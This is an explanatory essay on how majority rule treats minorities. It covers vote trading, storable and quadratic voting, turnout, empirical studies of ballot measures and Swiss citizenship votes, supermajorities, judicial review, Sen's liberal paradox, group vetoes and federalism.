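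But legislators 1 and 2 would make the same deal if legislator 3 lost 9 from each measure instead of 1, and total welfare would then fall by 10. The farmers' 51 road repairs come from a trade of this kind. Casella and Sanchez, who reviewed the research on vote trading, report that trading need not lead to the option that would beat all others, even when there is one, and that it can leave everybody worse off.

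Selling votes for money has a similar flaw. In the opening example, the 49 could defeat the measure by paying two of the 51 slightly more than 1 each to switch sides, which would be a good result overall. But they would also gain from doing this if the measure harmed them by only 0.5 each, even though the measure would then do more good than harm. They have to compensate only two of the 51 people who lose when the measure fails. Casella and Sanchez cite a theoretical result that a competitive market in votes lowers total welfare in a large electorate.

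### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella developed storable votes, a system that lets people save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. In a simple version for referendums, everyone has one regular vote on each measure and one bonus vote that they can add to any measure.

If the 49 opponents in the opening example all use their bonus votes on the measure, they have 98 votes against it. The 51 supporters have 51 votes, plus any bonus votes they add. The measure will fail unless at least 47 of them use their bonus votes on it. If they care more about other measures, they will mostly use those votes elsewhere.

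The system can also help a persistent minority. In the town with fixed blocs of 60 and 40, the smaller bloc can cast 80 votes on one measure and win if fewer than 20 of the other 60 voters use their bonus votes on the same measure. A bloc of 30 would lose every time, because it could cast only 60 votes against 70. When a bonus vote is worth one regular vote, a minority needs more than a third of the electorate to beat a united majority.

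The formula for the average benefit in the appendix to Casella and Sanchez's paper assumes a large electorate in which voters' preferences are independent and neither side tends to care more. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter's average intensity is 0.5, and the strongest of four preferences averages 0.8. By this formula, the gain over deciding by coin flips is then 12% larger with storable votes than with majority rule.

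*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that people in laboratory experiments spent more votes on the decisions they cared about most. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategy exactly, but their total gains came very close to the theory's predictions.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy as many votes as they like on a measure, but v votes cost v². The first vote costs 1, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and so on. A voter keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them.

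In the opening example, suppose the stakes are in dollars, v votes cost v² cents, and everyone thinks each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by two percentage points. An extra vote is worth 2 cents to someone with $1 at stake, who buys the first for 1 cent but not the second for 3. An extra vote is worth 20 cents to someone with $10 at stake, who buys ten votes for $1 in total, the last of which costs 19 cents. The measure fails by 490 votes to 51, the same ratio as the total stakes on each side.

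When the total price is the square of the number of votes bought, the cost of one more vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so a voter with ten times as much at stake stops at ten times as many votes. At a flat price per vote, a voter with $10 at stake would have no such stopping point and might keep buying until the money ran out.

The proportional result holds only if everyone has the same belief about how much an extra vote matters. Casella and Sanchez note that these beliefs generally differ slightly when voters behave strategically, though the differences may be too subtle for people to notice. They also cite proofs that, in large electorates, quadratic voting on a single measure selects the option with the highest total value if voters' values are independent.

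Voters can also use equal budgets of artificial credits, which they spread over several measures. The number of votes a person casts on a measure then shows how much it matters to them compared with the others on the ballot. Someone with 100 credits who cares about only one measure will cast ten votes on it, whether they have $1 or $10 at stake.

### A test on California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions being prepared for the November ballot. The propositions would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, required police to report undocumented immigrants, lengthened the time before teachers could get tenure, and required a public vote on large infrastructure bonds. Participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them.

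The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of two voting systems. Excluding unusable responses, 306 people had a bonus vote to add to one proposition and 313 used a simplified form of quadratic voting. People in the quadratic group could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1 each, on three with 1.2 each, on two with 1.5 each, or on one with 2. To encourage participants to take the choice seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

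Neither system changed any result. The immigration measure came closest. In the storable-votes group, it lost 129 to 125 under majority rule, although its supporters had given it more total points than its opponents had. The bonus votes should have corrected this, but with them the measure lost by a wider margin, 181 to 170.

Since this amounted to only one election per group, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 more for each by redrawing voters at random from the original participants. They tried several assumptions about how people use their votes and measured how much of the possible gain over coin-flip decisions each system achieved:

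| | Storable-votes group | Quadratic-voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority win | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible gain under the new system | 85% | 98% |

The improvements were not statistically significant. Majority rule already did well, especially in the quadratic group, which left little room for improvement. When the simulations used participants' actual choices, total welfare was lower than under majority rule in 28% of minority wins under storable votes and 36% under quadratic voting.

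People also tended to concentrate their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% put everything on one proposition, compared with the 24% that theory recommended. The points were only a rough measure of welfare, since participants had no financial reason to report them accurately and the points covered just four issues. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study of storable votes, had more encouraging results. In its simulations, minorities with particularly intense preferences won at least one contest 15–30% of the time, and total welfare rose in 85–95% of those cases. Together, the two studies suggest that these systems can help minorities with intense preferences without doing much harm on average, but they don't suggest that the gains would be large in a real election.

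### When turnout reflects intensity

Majority rule might not need a new kind of ballot if people who care little stay at home. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) proves that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, the option with the higher total welfare is almost certain to win a large election. That option can win even if 90% of people prefer the other one, as long as the remaining 10% care more than nine times as much.

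In their model, voting takes each person some time or trouble. People vote only if that burden is less than their stake multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result. If that chance were the same for everyone in a large electorate split 51 to 49, as in the opening example, opponents would turn out at about ten times the rate of supporters, and the measure would lose by roughly 490 to 51.

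The chance of casting a decisive vote isn't quite the same for both sides, because an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that is behind. This narrows the gap between the sides but can't reverse it. If the supporters were expected to win, each of their votes would be less likely to be decisive than an opponent's. They would then have both a lower total stake and a weaker reason to vote, so they couldn't be expected to win.

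The theorem requires that the burden of voting be unrelated to which side people are on or how much they care. It fails if, say, the minority lives far from the polling stations. It also assumes that people vote only to affect the result, which implies that turnout falls towards zero percent as the electorate grows. Turnout in national elections is often above half, so many people must have other reasons to vote, such as duty or habit, and these need not depend on how much they care about the result. Compulsory voting removes the effect. The published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015), allows for more uncertainty about the size of the electorate but needs further conditions, without which the option with lower total welfare can win.

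Requiring a larger majority does not have the same property. In the 2012 draft, a two-thirds rule weights the welfare of a measure's opponents four times as heavily as that of its supporters. Supporters need twice as many votes, and each opponent has a stronger reason to turn out because a vote against is about twice as likely to decide the result as a vote for.

### Collusion, unequal wealth and strongly held mistakes

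Each of these remedies can fail if voters coordinate. Under quadratic voting, ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can buy one vote each for a total of 10 credits, so a voter can gain a lot by using fake accounts. Real voters can also gain by cooperating. Suppose four people have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different measure. Acting alone, each casts ten votes for their own measure. If they all agree to spend 25 credits on each of the four measures, every measure gets five votes from each person, or 20 in total. This doubles the votes for each measure, although nobody's preferences have become stronger. A secret ballot makes such a deal hard to enforce, but close friends or loyal party members may keep it anyway.

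Storable votes are also vulnerable to coordination. In the town of 60 and 40, the larger bloc needs 21 bonus votes to defeat the smaller one on a given measure. With 60 bonus votes it can defend two measures but not three, so the smaller bloc can still win if there are three or more measures and it keeps its plans secret. Turnout stops reflecting intensity if a well-organised party gets its lukewarm supporters to the polls.

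Unequal wealth is mainly a problem where votes cost money. Suppose the 51 supporters in the opening example are so rich that a dollar matters a tenth as much to them as to the 49 opponents. Each supporter would then pay as much to gain 1 unit of welfare as an opponent would to avoid losing 10. Under quadratic voting, people on both sides would buy ten votes each, and the measure would pass by 510 to 490 even though it lowers total welfare by 439 units. Equal budgets of credits or bonus votes avoid this problem, but they treat everyone's total stake as equal. Voluntary turnout only partly avoids it, since an hour in a queue may cost a worker wages that a salaried employee would still receive.

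Voters' mistakes are harder to deal with, because the intensity of a preference depends on what the voter believes is at stake. Suppose a new clinic would benefit all 100 voters by 1 each, but 49 of them wrongly believe it would harm them by 10. Majority rule approves the clinic by 51 to 49. Quadratic voting rejects it by 490 to 51, because the mistaken voters are also the most worried. Storable votes and voluntary turnout would tend to fail in the same way.

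A false belief can also make a majority care strongly about an outcome. Suppose 600 residents wrongly think that a chapel spreads disease and value closing it at 8 each, while its 400 worshippers value keeping it open at 10 each. Each worshipper cares more than each opponent, but the majority still wins under quadratic voting, by 4,800 votes to 4,000.

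## What happened when majorities voted on minorities' rights

In more than half of US states, and in many other countries, citizens sometimes vote directly on laws. They may vote on an initiative, which supporters put on the ballot by collecting signatures, or on a measure that a legislature has proposed or passed, which is called a referendum. Critics since Madison have feared that minorities do worse in such votes than in legislatures. Since legislatures also decide by majority, any difference must come from who votes and what constrains them.

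### Counting ballot measures

Barbara Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) examined more than three decades of US ballot measures in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

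The political scientists Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that the result depended on which cases Gamble chose. Gamble counted both city and state votes. Donovan and Bowler found that statewide initiatives targeting gay rights passed less often than other initiatives, as Lewis (2008) reports in *Majority Rule*. They also argued that restrictions do better in small local electorates than in large, varied ones, much as Madison would have predicted.

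Pass rates also depend on what reaches the ballot. If campaigners collect signatures only for restrictions that are already popular, most restrictions will pass, even if voters would reject nearly all other restrictions. Dyck and Lascher avoided this problem by looking at what was proposed. Among California's initiatives from 1946 to 2016, they found 15 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, ethnic, language, sexual or ideological minorities and only one to expand civil rights. These counts show how campaigners used the initiative, but not what the legislature would have done without it.

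### Who loses in California

Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, asked how often individual voters were on the losing side. They used 17 *Los Angeles Times* exit polls from 1978 to 2000, which recorded about 195,000 votes on 51 California propositions. The table gives their estimates of how likely voters alike in income, education, age, party and other characteristics were to be on the winning side.

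| Voter | All propositions | Issues minority voters called most important | Propositions targeting minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

Across all propositions, the gaps are small. White voters were a large majority of the electorate, but they seldom voted as a bloc. On the average proposition, only 61% of them were on the same side, and they often agreed with everyone else. By this measure, California's minorities were not persistently outvoted.

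Under majority rule, the average voter wins more than half the time, even in a town with two fixed blocs, so a success rate above half is less reassuring than it sounds. The rate also doesn't measure how much each vote matters to the voter. Someone who wins on four bond measures but loses on a measure that takes away their child's schooling has an 80% success rate.

Latino voters lost most often on the propositions that targeted minorities. In 1994, for example, 63% of white voters and 23% of Latino voters supported Proposition 187, which denied most public services to undocumented immigrants. Only eight of the 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970 explicitly targeted racial or ethnic groups, and Hajnal and colleagues had adequate data on six. They concluded that the system had little bias overall but that Latinos had "much to worry about" when a vote targeted their rights.

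Being outvoted is also an imperfect measure of harm. Courts struck down most of Proposition 187, so its practical effect was less severe than the vote suggested. And groups are seldom unanimous. In 1998, 37% of Latino voters supported a measure to dismantle bilingual education, which most studies would count as directed against them.

### Comparing states

None of these counts has a control group, so they can't show whether a legislature would have passed the same restrictions. *Bypassing the Representational Filter* (2011) tried to fill this gap by comparing states with and without direct democracy, using data from all 50 states from 1995 to 2004. It included ordinary bills as well as ballot measures, and found that anti-minority proposals were more likely to pass in states with direct democracy.

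Initiatives can also affect which bills legislators pass. Lewis explains that legislators who expect a popular restriction to reach the ballot may pass a milder version themselves, which a study of ballot measures alone would miss.

States with initiatives differ from the rest in many other ways. They are much less common in the South, for instance, where the history of race relations is different. A gap between the two groups of states could come from their voters, their parties or their past. To isolate the effect of the voting method, a researcher would want the same places to change method at a time they didn't choose.

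### Swiss votes on individual immigrants

In Switzerland, the municipality where an immigrant lives decides whether to grant citizenship. In most municipalities, citizens used to vote on each applicant, usually by a show of hands at an assembly. A few municipalities used secret ballots, and every voter there received a leaflet beforehand describing the applicants' jobs, schooling, family, language skills and origins. Applicants who received a majority of yes votes became Swiss.

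For *Who Gets a Swiss Passport*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013) collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 such votes, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Because they had the same written information as the voters, they could compare applicants who looked alike on paper except for one characteristic. On average, 37% of voters voted no, and voters rejected 24% of applicants. The table shows how much some characteristics changed the share of no votes.

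| Applicant's characteristic | Change in no votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia, compared with northern or western Europe | +15 |
| From Turkey, compared with northern or western Europe | +13 |
| Had been unemployed | +6 |
| Most skilled occupations, compared with least skilled | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2 |
| Ten more years of residence | −1.7 |

Applicants' origin mattered more than anything else they could show. Those whom officials described as speaking the local dialect perfectly did not do significantly better, although those whose German was described as insufficient did about 20 points worse. At the rates in the table, a Turkish applicant would have needed more than 75 extra years of residence to offset the effect of their origin.

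Majority rule magnified the effect. An applicant with 40% no votes becomes a citizen, but the same applicant with 15 points more is rejected. The penalty for Yugoslav or Turkish origin therefore raised the chance of rejection by roughly 29 percentage points, more than the average rejection rate.

Some of these voters may have been using origin to guess how well applicants had integrated. If so, good credentials should have helped applicants from distrusted countries most, and they did. But the penalty was also nearly three times as large in the municipalities most hostile to immigration as in the least hostile, which suggests dislike. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute about 40% of the discrimination to guesswork about integration and 60% to dislike. In a 2008 poll cited in Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013), 88% of Swiss voters said country of origin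 should play no part in these decisions, but a secret ballot let people take it into account without explaining themselves.

The 44 municipalities held only about 4% of the Swiss population, but they resembled the rest of the country in most respects and were, if anything, slightly less hostile to immigration. Some voters knew applicants personally or had heard gossip about them, but Hainmueller and Hangartner calculate that such private knowledge would have to be enormously influential to explain away the effect of origin. Their study leaves out people who never applied because they expected to lose, so it probably understates the total discrimination.

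Whether a rejection counts as oppression is debatable. Rejected applicants kept their residence permits and could apply again, but they couldn't vote and lacked a citizen's unconditional right to stay. *Catalyst or Crown* (2017), by Hainmueller and two colleagues, compared immigrants who had narrowly won their votes with similar immigrants who had narrowly lost. The winners were much better integrated in the long term, and the benefit was largest for the most marginalised groups, who were also the most likely to be rejected.

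### From citizens to councils

In July 2003, the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Applicants had a right to appeal, so whoever rejected them had to give reasons, and voters in a secret ballot give none. A 2004 ruling cast doubt on votes at assemblies too, and several cantons then passed laws that gave the decision to elected municipal councils. In all, about 600 municipalities had to switch.

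Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009 in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities* (2019). When citizens voted on citizenship applications, about 2% of eligible foreigners became Swiss each year. Letting councils decide instead raised this rate by 1.22 percentage points, an increase of about 60% (95% confidence interval: 44% to 79%). The effect grew over the next three years, until the rate was more than double the old one. They estimate that about 12,000 people gained citizenship over five years who would not have under the old system.

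This comes much closer to a causal test than the American studies do. Each municipality is compared with itself before and after the switch, so lasting differences in culture or politics can't explain the change. Rates didn't jump after the rulings in municipalities that hadn't switched, which is evidence against a nationwide shift. Courts and cantons dictated the timing, so it is unlikely that towns switched because they were already becoming more welcoming. A sudden improvement in applicants can't explain the jump either, because applications took three to five years to reach a vote. People who had applied before anyone knew of the change faced citizens or councillors depending on when their turn came.

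Hainmueller and Hangartner also checked whether something other than the switch had caused the increase. In the five years before the switch, naturalisation rates in the switching municipalities followed the same trend as elsewhere. A general change in mood or migration should also have increased naturalisations of people married to Swiss citizens, which the federal government handles through a simplified procedure, but these did not rise.

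It is less clear why councils were more generous. Hainmueller and Hangartner think it was mainly because councillors had to justify a rejection and a court could overturn it. Of the 37 municipal secretaries who discussed causes in interviews, 25 said that the duty to give reasons played a major role. One said that politicians "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle". Voters' ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because they had often had plenty of information about the applicants. Approvals rose most for applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey and in the most hostile municipalities, and hardly rose in the least hostile ones.

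Another possibility is that councillors were more tolerant than their neighbours. Hainmueller and Hangartner reply that tolerance would have raised rates by similar amounts everywhere. This isn't entirely convincing, because a tolerant council can't raise the rate much in a town that already accepts nearly everyone. They also found that when more rejected applicants won appeals, councils approved more people the following year, while citizens' votes didn't change. But the figures for citizens' votes come from only 79 yearly observations in 35 municipalities. The increase is well established, and the duty to give reasons is a likely but less certain cause.

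The result may not hold for votes on other subjects. Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that direct votes would harm minorities more when they concern a whole group, because people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the group they belong to. International surveys also place the Swiss among the Europeans least hostile to immigrants. Nobody has yet tested another kind of decision equally well.

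### Who may vote

A vote on citizenship also helps decide who can vote later. A majority that keeps rejecting the same group can preserve its own majority, and the rejected applicants can't vote against it. In Davos and Chur, even most Swiss residents had no say. Only the Burghers, members of long-established families who made up about 20% of the total, voted on applicants.

On 1 February 1959, Switzerland held a referendum on giving women the vote in national elections. Only men could vote, and about 67% of those who took part rejected it. May's conditions take the set of voters as given, but this vote excluded the people whose rights were at stake, about half the country's adults.

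If as many women as men had voted, the measure would have needed just over two-thirds of the women's votes to pass. But letting women vote would have assumed the answer to the question on the ballot. An earlier referendum on whether women could vote in this one would have raised the same question. A majority vote can't settle who gets to vote, because nobody can count a majority until they know whose votes to count. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

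One proposed answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote. This would have included Swiss women, but it might also give foreigners a vote on Swiss trade policy. Another is that everyone who must obey a state's laws should have a say in making them. This is easier to apply and would include women and probably long-term immigrants, though it doesn't specify how long someone must stay to qualify. Both are principles about political equality, and people have to accept one of them, or a similar one, before they can hold a fair vote.

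Swiss men approved women's suffrage in 1971, by about the same margin as they had rejected it in 1959. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden barred women from voting in cantonal elections until 1990, when men at its open-air assembly again voted no and the Federal Court overruled them. In 1910, male voters in Oklahoma rejected a measure to let women vote, and those in Oregon rejected one to let female taxpayers vote, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Statewide Initiatives 1904 2000*.

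Voters can be unrepresentative of the population even where the law excludes few people. By 2000, racial and ethnic minorities made up about half of California's population, but 68% of its voters were white, partly because many minority residents were not citizens or did not turn out. The majority of voters who passed Proposition 187 were therefore not necessarily a majority of the people living under the law.

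### Harmful legislatures and generous voters

Legislatures have a long record of oppressing minorities too. In a 2005 review, which Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, the economist John Matsusaka noted that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South. Elected officials, not voters in a referendum, interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Matsusaka found no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermined minority rights more regularly than legislatures did. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government takes a similar view of the research as a whole. The Swiss study is good evidence that direct democracy can be worse for minorities, but it doesn't change legislatures' own record of oppressing them.

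Voters have also extended or protected minorities' rights. In 2012, majorities in Washington, Maine and Maryland approved same-sex marriage, as The Monkey Cage's *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities* (2013) notes. Californians had voted to ban it four years earlier. In 2008, 64% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to let municipalities decide citizenship by secret ballot again, a power the court had removed, and to end the right of appeal.

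Recent American examples mostly concern abortion. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, leaving the matter to voters and legislatures. In *The Promise and Peril of Direct Democracy After Dobbs*, Murray and Shaw (2026) describe how voters then protected abortion rights in conservative states such as Kansas and Missouri as well as in liberal ones such as Vermont. They argue that direct votes can correct legislatures made unresponsive by gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for party advantage. Irish voters had legalised abortion in a 2018 national referendum (Matsusaka, 2025).

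The votes on abortion are weak evidence about how majorities treat minorities. Women are about half the electorate, and where a majority supports abortion rights, majority rule will protect those rights. Murray and Shaw themselves see "scant reason to believe" that direct democracy will reliably protect unpopular groups. They describe how Californians voted after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to put a right to discriminate in housing into the state constitution, and how voters in Michigan and Arizona banned affirmative action.

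International counts are more favourable to direct democracy than Gamble's. Geißel, Krämling and Paulus studied European referendums from 1990 to 2015 and found that, of the measures that passed, slightly more promoted equality than reduced it. A companion study of the Global South and Oceania, summarised in The Living Library's *Direct Democracy and Equality*, also found more measures aimed at increasing equality. But both studies count measures on economic and political equality in general, so a popular welfare measure could offset a vote against a small religious group. Like Gamble's, they also lack a control group.

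Occasionally voters and representatives consider the same question. In 2009, the Swiss government and parliament recommended rejecting a ban on new minarets, but 57.5% of voters approved the ban. In 2018, Taiwanese voters rejected same-sex marriage. The legislature legalised it the following year, though under a deadline set by the constitutional court. In both cases the representatives were kinder to the minority than the voters were, but a handful of well-known cases can't establish a general rule.

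Direct votes therefore seem riskier than votes by representatives when the question singles out an unpopular group, but not noticeably worse on most other questions. Representatives probably protect a minority better when someone can hold them to account for how they treat it. The Swiss councillors answered to the same voters who had been rejecting Yugoslav and Turkish applicants, but they also had to give reasons that a court would accept. The Southern legislators who passed the Jim Crow laws answered mainly to white voters, and for decades the courts let most of those laws stand.

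## Rules that limit or share a majority's power

Constitutions contain many counter-majoritarian rules, which stop a majority from getting its way. Some, such as a two-thirds requirement, violate neutrality, and others, such as a veto for a particular group, violate anonymity.

### Supermajority thresholds

A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority, such as 60% or two-thirds, to make a change. Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off gives a way to choose the threshold. In the example of the 100 farmers, a coalition of 51 gained $9 each by making everyone share the bill for their road repairs. In a coalition of 61, each member would pay $61 for repairs worth $60, so a threshold of 61 votes stops the scheme.

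Now suppose the farmers need a bridge that costs $5,000 and is worth $100 to each of them. If they split the bill equally, everyone gains $50. With a threshold of 61 votes, a farmer who demands a special payment can be refused, because the others can pass the plan without that vote. Under unanimity, any farmer could hold out for almost $4,950, the combined gain of the other 99. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book that sets out the trade-off, compares each voter's consent under unanimity to a monopoly. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing.

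Buchanan and Tullock argued that people can accept a fairly low voting threshold for ordinary public services, such as schooling or fire safety, but should want close to unanimity for changes to established personal or property rights. A zoning board, for instance, may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners before it changes what someone can build on a plot.

This reasoning starts from existing rights, which is a serious weakness where those rights are unjust. Under a unanimity rule, no state could have abolished slavery without the slaveholders' consent.

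### Who gains from a higher threshold

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argued that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any higher threshold, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. In a group of 100, a voter who can't assemble 51 people behind something better can't assemble 52 either. Raising the threshold therefore never lets a voter overturn an outcome they couldn't overturn before, and it may add to the outcomes they can't overturn. The worst outcome that the voter could be stuck with stays the same or gets worse.

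Raising the number of votes needed to pass a proposal can remove a small group's influence. Suppose a council has two factions of three members and one of two. Under majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, and any two factions can pass it together, so the smallest is as useful an ally as the others. If the threshold rises to six, the two larger factions can still pass proposals together, but neither can do so with the smallest. A threshold of seven gives all three factions a veto, which makes existing policy very hard to change.

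Supermajority rules mainly help people who want to keep things as they are. For decades, Southern senators blocked civil rights bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority of the US Senate prevent a vote by refusing to end debate.

McGann's argument is weaker where coalitions never shift. In the town with fixed blocs of 60 and 40, the 40 can't overturn anything under majority rule, so a threshold of 61 takes no power from them and lets them block new laws that would harm them, though they still can't pass anything. But a tenants' group with 40 votes and 15 sympathetic neighbours could win a rent law under majority rule and not with a threshold of 61. A persistent minority that fears new laws should therefore want a high threshold, while a minority that needs them usually should not.

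### Rights enforced by courts

A constitutional right puts some decisions beyond an ordinary majority, and judicial review lets courts strike down laws that violate it. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely defended a limited form of judicial review. He thought judges should step in when those in power obstruct the means of removing them, such as free speech and the vote, or when hostility shuts a minority out of normal political bargaining, but should not impose their own values. He built on a footnote to a 1938 Supreme Court judgment, which suggested that courts might look harder at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities". On this approach, a court would help a religious group that nobody will work with, but not cyclists who lose a vote on a bike lane, because the cyclists can look for allies next year.

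Ely's test is hard to apply because judges have to tell prejudice from justified disapproval. Burglars, for example, are an unpopular group whom the law treats harshly, but nobody thinks courts should protect them from the majority. Distinguishing such cases from prejudice requires the kind of moral judgement that Ely wanted judges to avoid.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron set out the best-known objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). People disagree in good faith about what rights require, and so do judges. When judges disagree, they vote, and five can outvote four. Judicial review is therefore still majority rule, but by a majority of a small court that voters can't remove instead of a majority of elected representatives.

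Waldron also pointed out that the people who lose a vote about rights may not be the people whose rights are at stake. For example, someone who campaigns against the death penalty and loses may never be in danger of execution. Waldron restricted his argument to societies with working democratic institutions, where most people take rights seriously. He allowed that it might not hold for minorities who face widespread prejudice, which brings his view of those minorities close to Ely's.

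*In Defense of Judicial Review* (2010) answers Waldron by arguing that judges are much freer than legislators to protect groups that are neither powerful nor popular. Legislators have to please ordinary citizens, and the paper cites opinion research showing that those citizens' commitment to individual rights is ambivalent and easily swayed. The paper does not claim that judges understand rights better than legislators do.

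Another defence of judicial review treats the court as a second safety check. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, 20 of which violate someone's rights, and a court strikes down half of the bad laws and, by mistake, a tenth of the good ones. The court stops 10 bad laws and loses 8 good ones. This is worthwhile if a bad law does at least as much harm as a good law does good. If only 10 of the 100 laws are bad, the same court stops 5 bad laws and loses 9 good ones, so a bad law would have to do nearly twice as much harm as a good law does good for review to be worthwhile. The case for judicial review is therefore weaker where the legislature already respects rights, which fits Waldron's restriction.

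### What constitutional rights change in practice

Both sides of this debate assume that governments obey courts. Chilton and Versteeg (2018), in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, present data suggesting that independent courts do not make governments more likely to respect constitutional rights. They offer four possible reasons: governments retaliate against courts that obstruct them too often, courts avoid high-profile clashes, court rulings mostly match what the majority wants, and courts are poorly equipped to handle some violations, such as torture. The third reason is the most troubling for a persistent minority, which needs a court most when the majority is against it.

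*Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) concludes that Poland's government largely succeeded in eroding judicial independence, while Israel's courts have so far resisted similar efforts. A party that expects to lose office sometimes has a reason to keep courts independent, since it may need their protection later, but a permanent majority has no such reason. Strong courts may therefore be least likely under a permanent majority, where minorities most need them.

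Some constitutional rights seem to restrain governments better than others. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested six political rights, separating those people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a party, from those they hold as individuals. A union has members, money and a motive to defend its right to exist, which a lone speaker or prisoner may lack. In *Measuring Impact in Constitutional Law*, they argue that rights protecting organisations can be powerful tools against repression, while individual rights often fail to constrain governments. They put freedom of religion in the stronger group. On the blog Summary, Judgment, they compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down but can't always stop it.

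The Swiss citizenship rulings are a possible counterexample because they helped thousands of individual applicants who had no organisation of their own, but they constrained municipal councils in a country where officials generally obey judges. International comparisons also include governments that adopt rights for show, and a weak average effect can hide strong effects in some countries. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that a written right is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that rights never help.

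### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can conflict with what everyone wants, as well as with what a majority wants. Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. There are three possible outcomes: the prude reads the book, the lewd person reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
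|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book than let the lewd person enjoy it, and the lewd person is amused by the thought of the prude having to read it. Suppose each has the right to choose between reading the book and having nobody read it.

1. The prude prefers not to read it, so "nobody" beats "Prude reads it".
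2. The lewd person prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody".
3. Both would rather the prude read it than the lewd person, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

Every option in the example loses to another. Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no rule covering all possible preferences can both follow every unanimous preference and give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each.

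The conflict arises because each person has preferences about what the other reads. One solution is to ignore such preferences, just as a town might ignore objections from residents who merely dislike knowing that other people worship in the chapel. Another is to let the two agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd person won't, but someone would then have to monitor what two adults read at home. Anyone who wants a private sphere has to accept that it will sometimes produce results that everyone would have voted against.

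### Group vetoes

Some constitutions require the consent of particular groups. In the nineteenth century, the American politician John C. Calhoun argued that a majority of each major interest in society should have to approve government action. He was defending the slave states, which had something close to a veto while they held half the seats in the Senate.

Northern Ireland's veto has a better purpose. Under the Good Friday Agreement, members of the new Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and certain decisions need substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. The agreement also let any 30 members extend this requirement to an ordinary vote by signing a "petition of concern". Such a rule would have greatly helped Catholics in the old parliament.

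The veto has also blocked rights for other people. In November 2015, a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with a petition of concern. Members who register as "other" count towards neither of the two blocs, so they have less influence on the most sensitive votes. Power-sharing can also collapse. Northern Ireland had no functioning executive for three years from January 2017, after one of the two main parties withdrew.

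When a constitution gives some groups special powers, it has to name those groups, and it may leave others out. Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves its presidency and the upper house of its parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not stand for either.

### Federalism

Federalism gives some decisions to smaller units, such as states or provinces, where a national minority may be the majority. Hobbs notes that Canada gives Quebec, which is mainly French-speaking, some powers that other provinces lack.

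Suppose the town of 60 and 40 is split into two districts of 50 people, with the whole smaller bloc in the first district alongside ten members of the larger one. If each district decides its own affairs, the smaller bloc wins in the first and the larger bloc wins in the second. Then 90 people get their way, compared with 60 under a town-wide vote, and everyone still has an equal vote.

But if the blocs live side by side, each district splits 30 to 20 and nothing changes. Some decisions also can't be divided, since a river that floods one district may flood the other. And the ten people left in the first district become a local minority. The partition of Ireland created such a minority. Protestants would have been a minority in a self-governing Ireland, but partition made them a majority in Northern Ireland, with Catholics as the new minority. In the United States, state powers helped Southern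 majorities maintain segregation.

### Sharing a series of decisions

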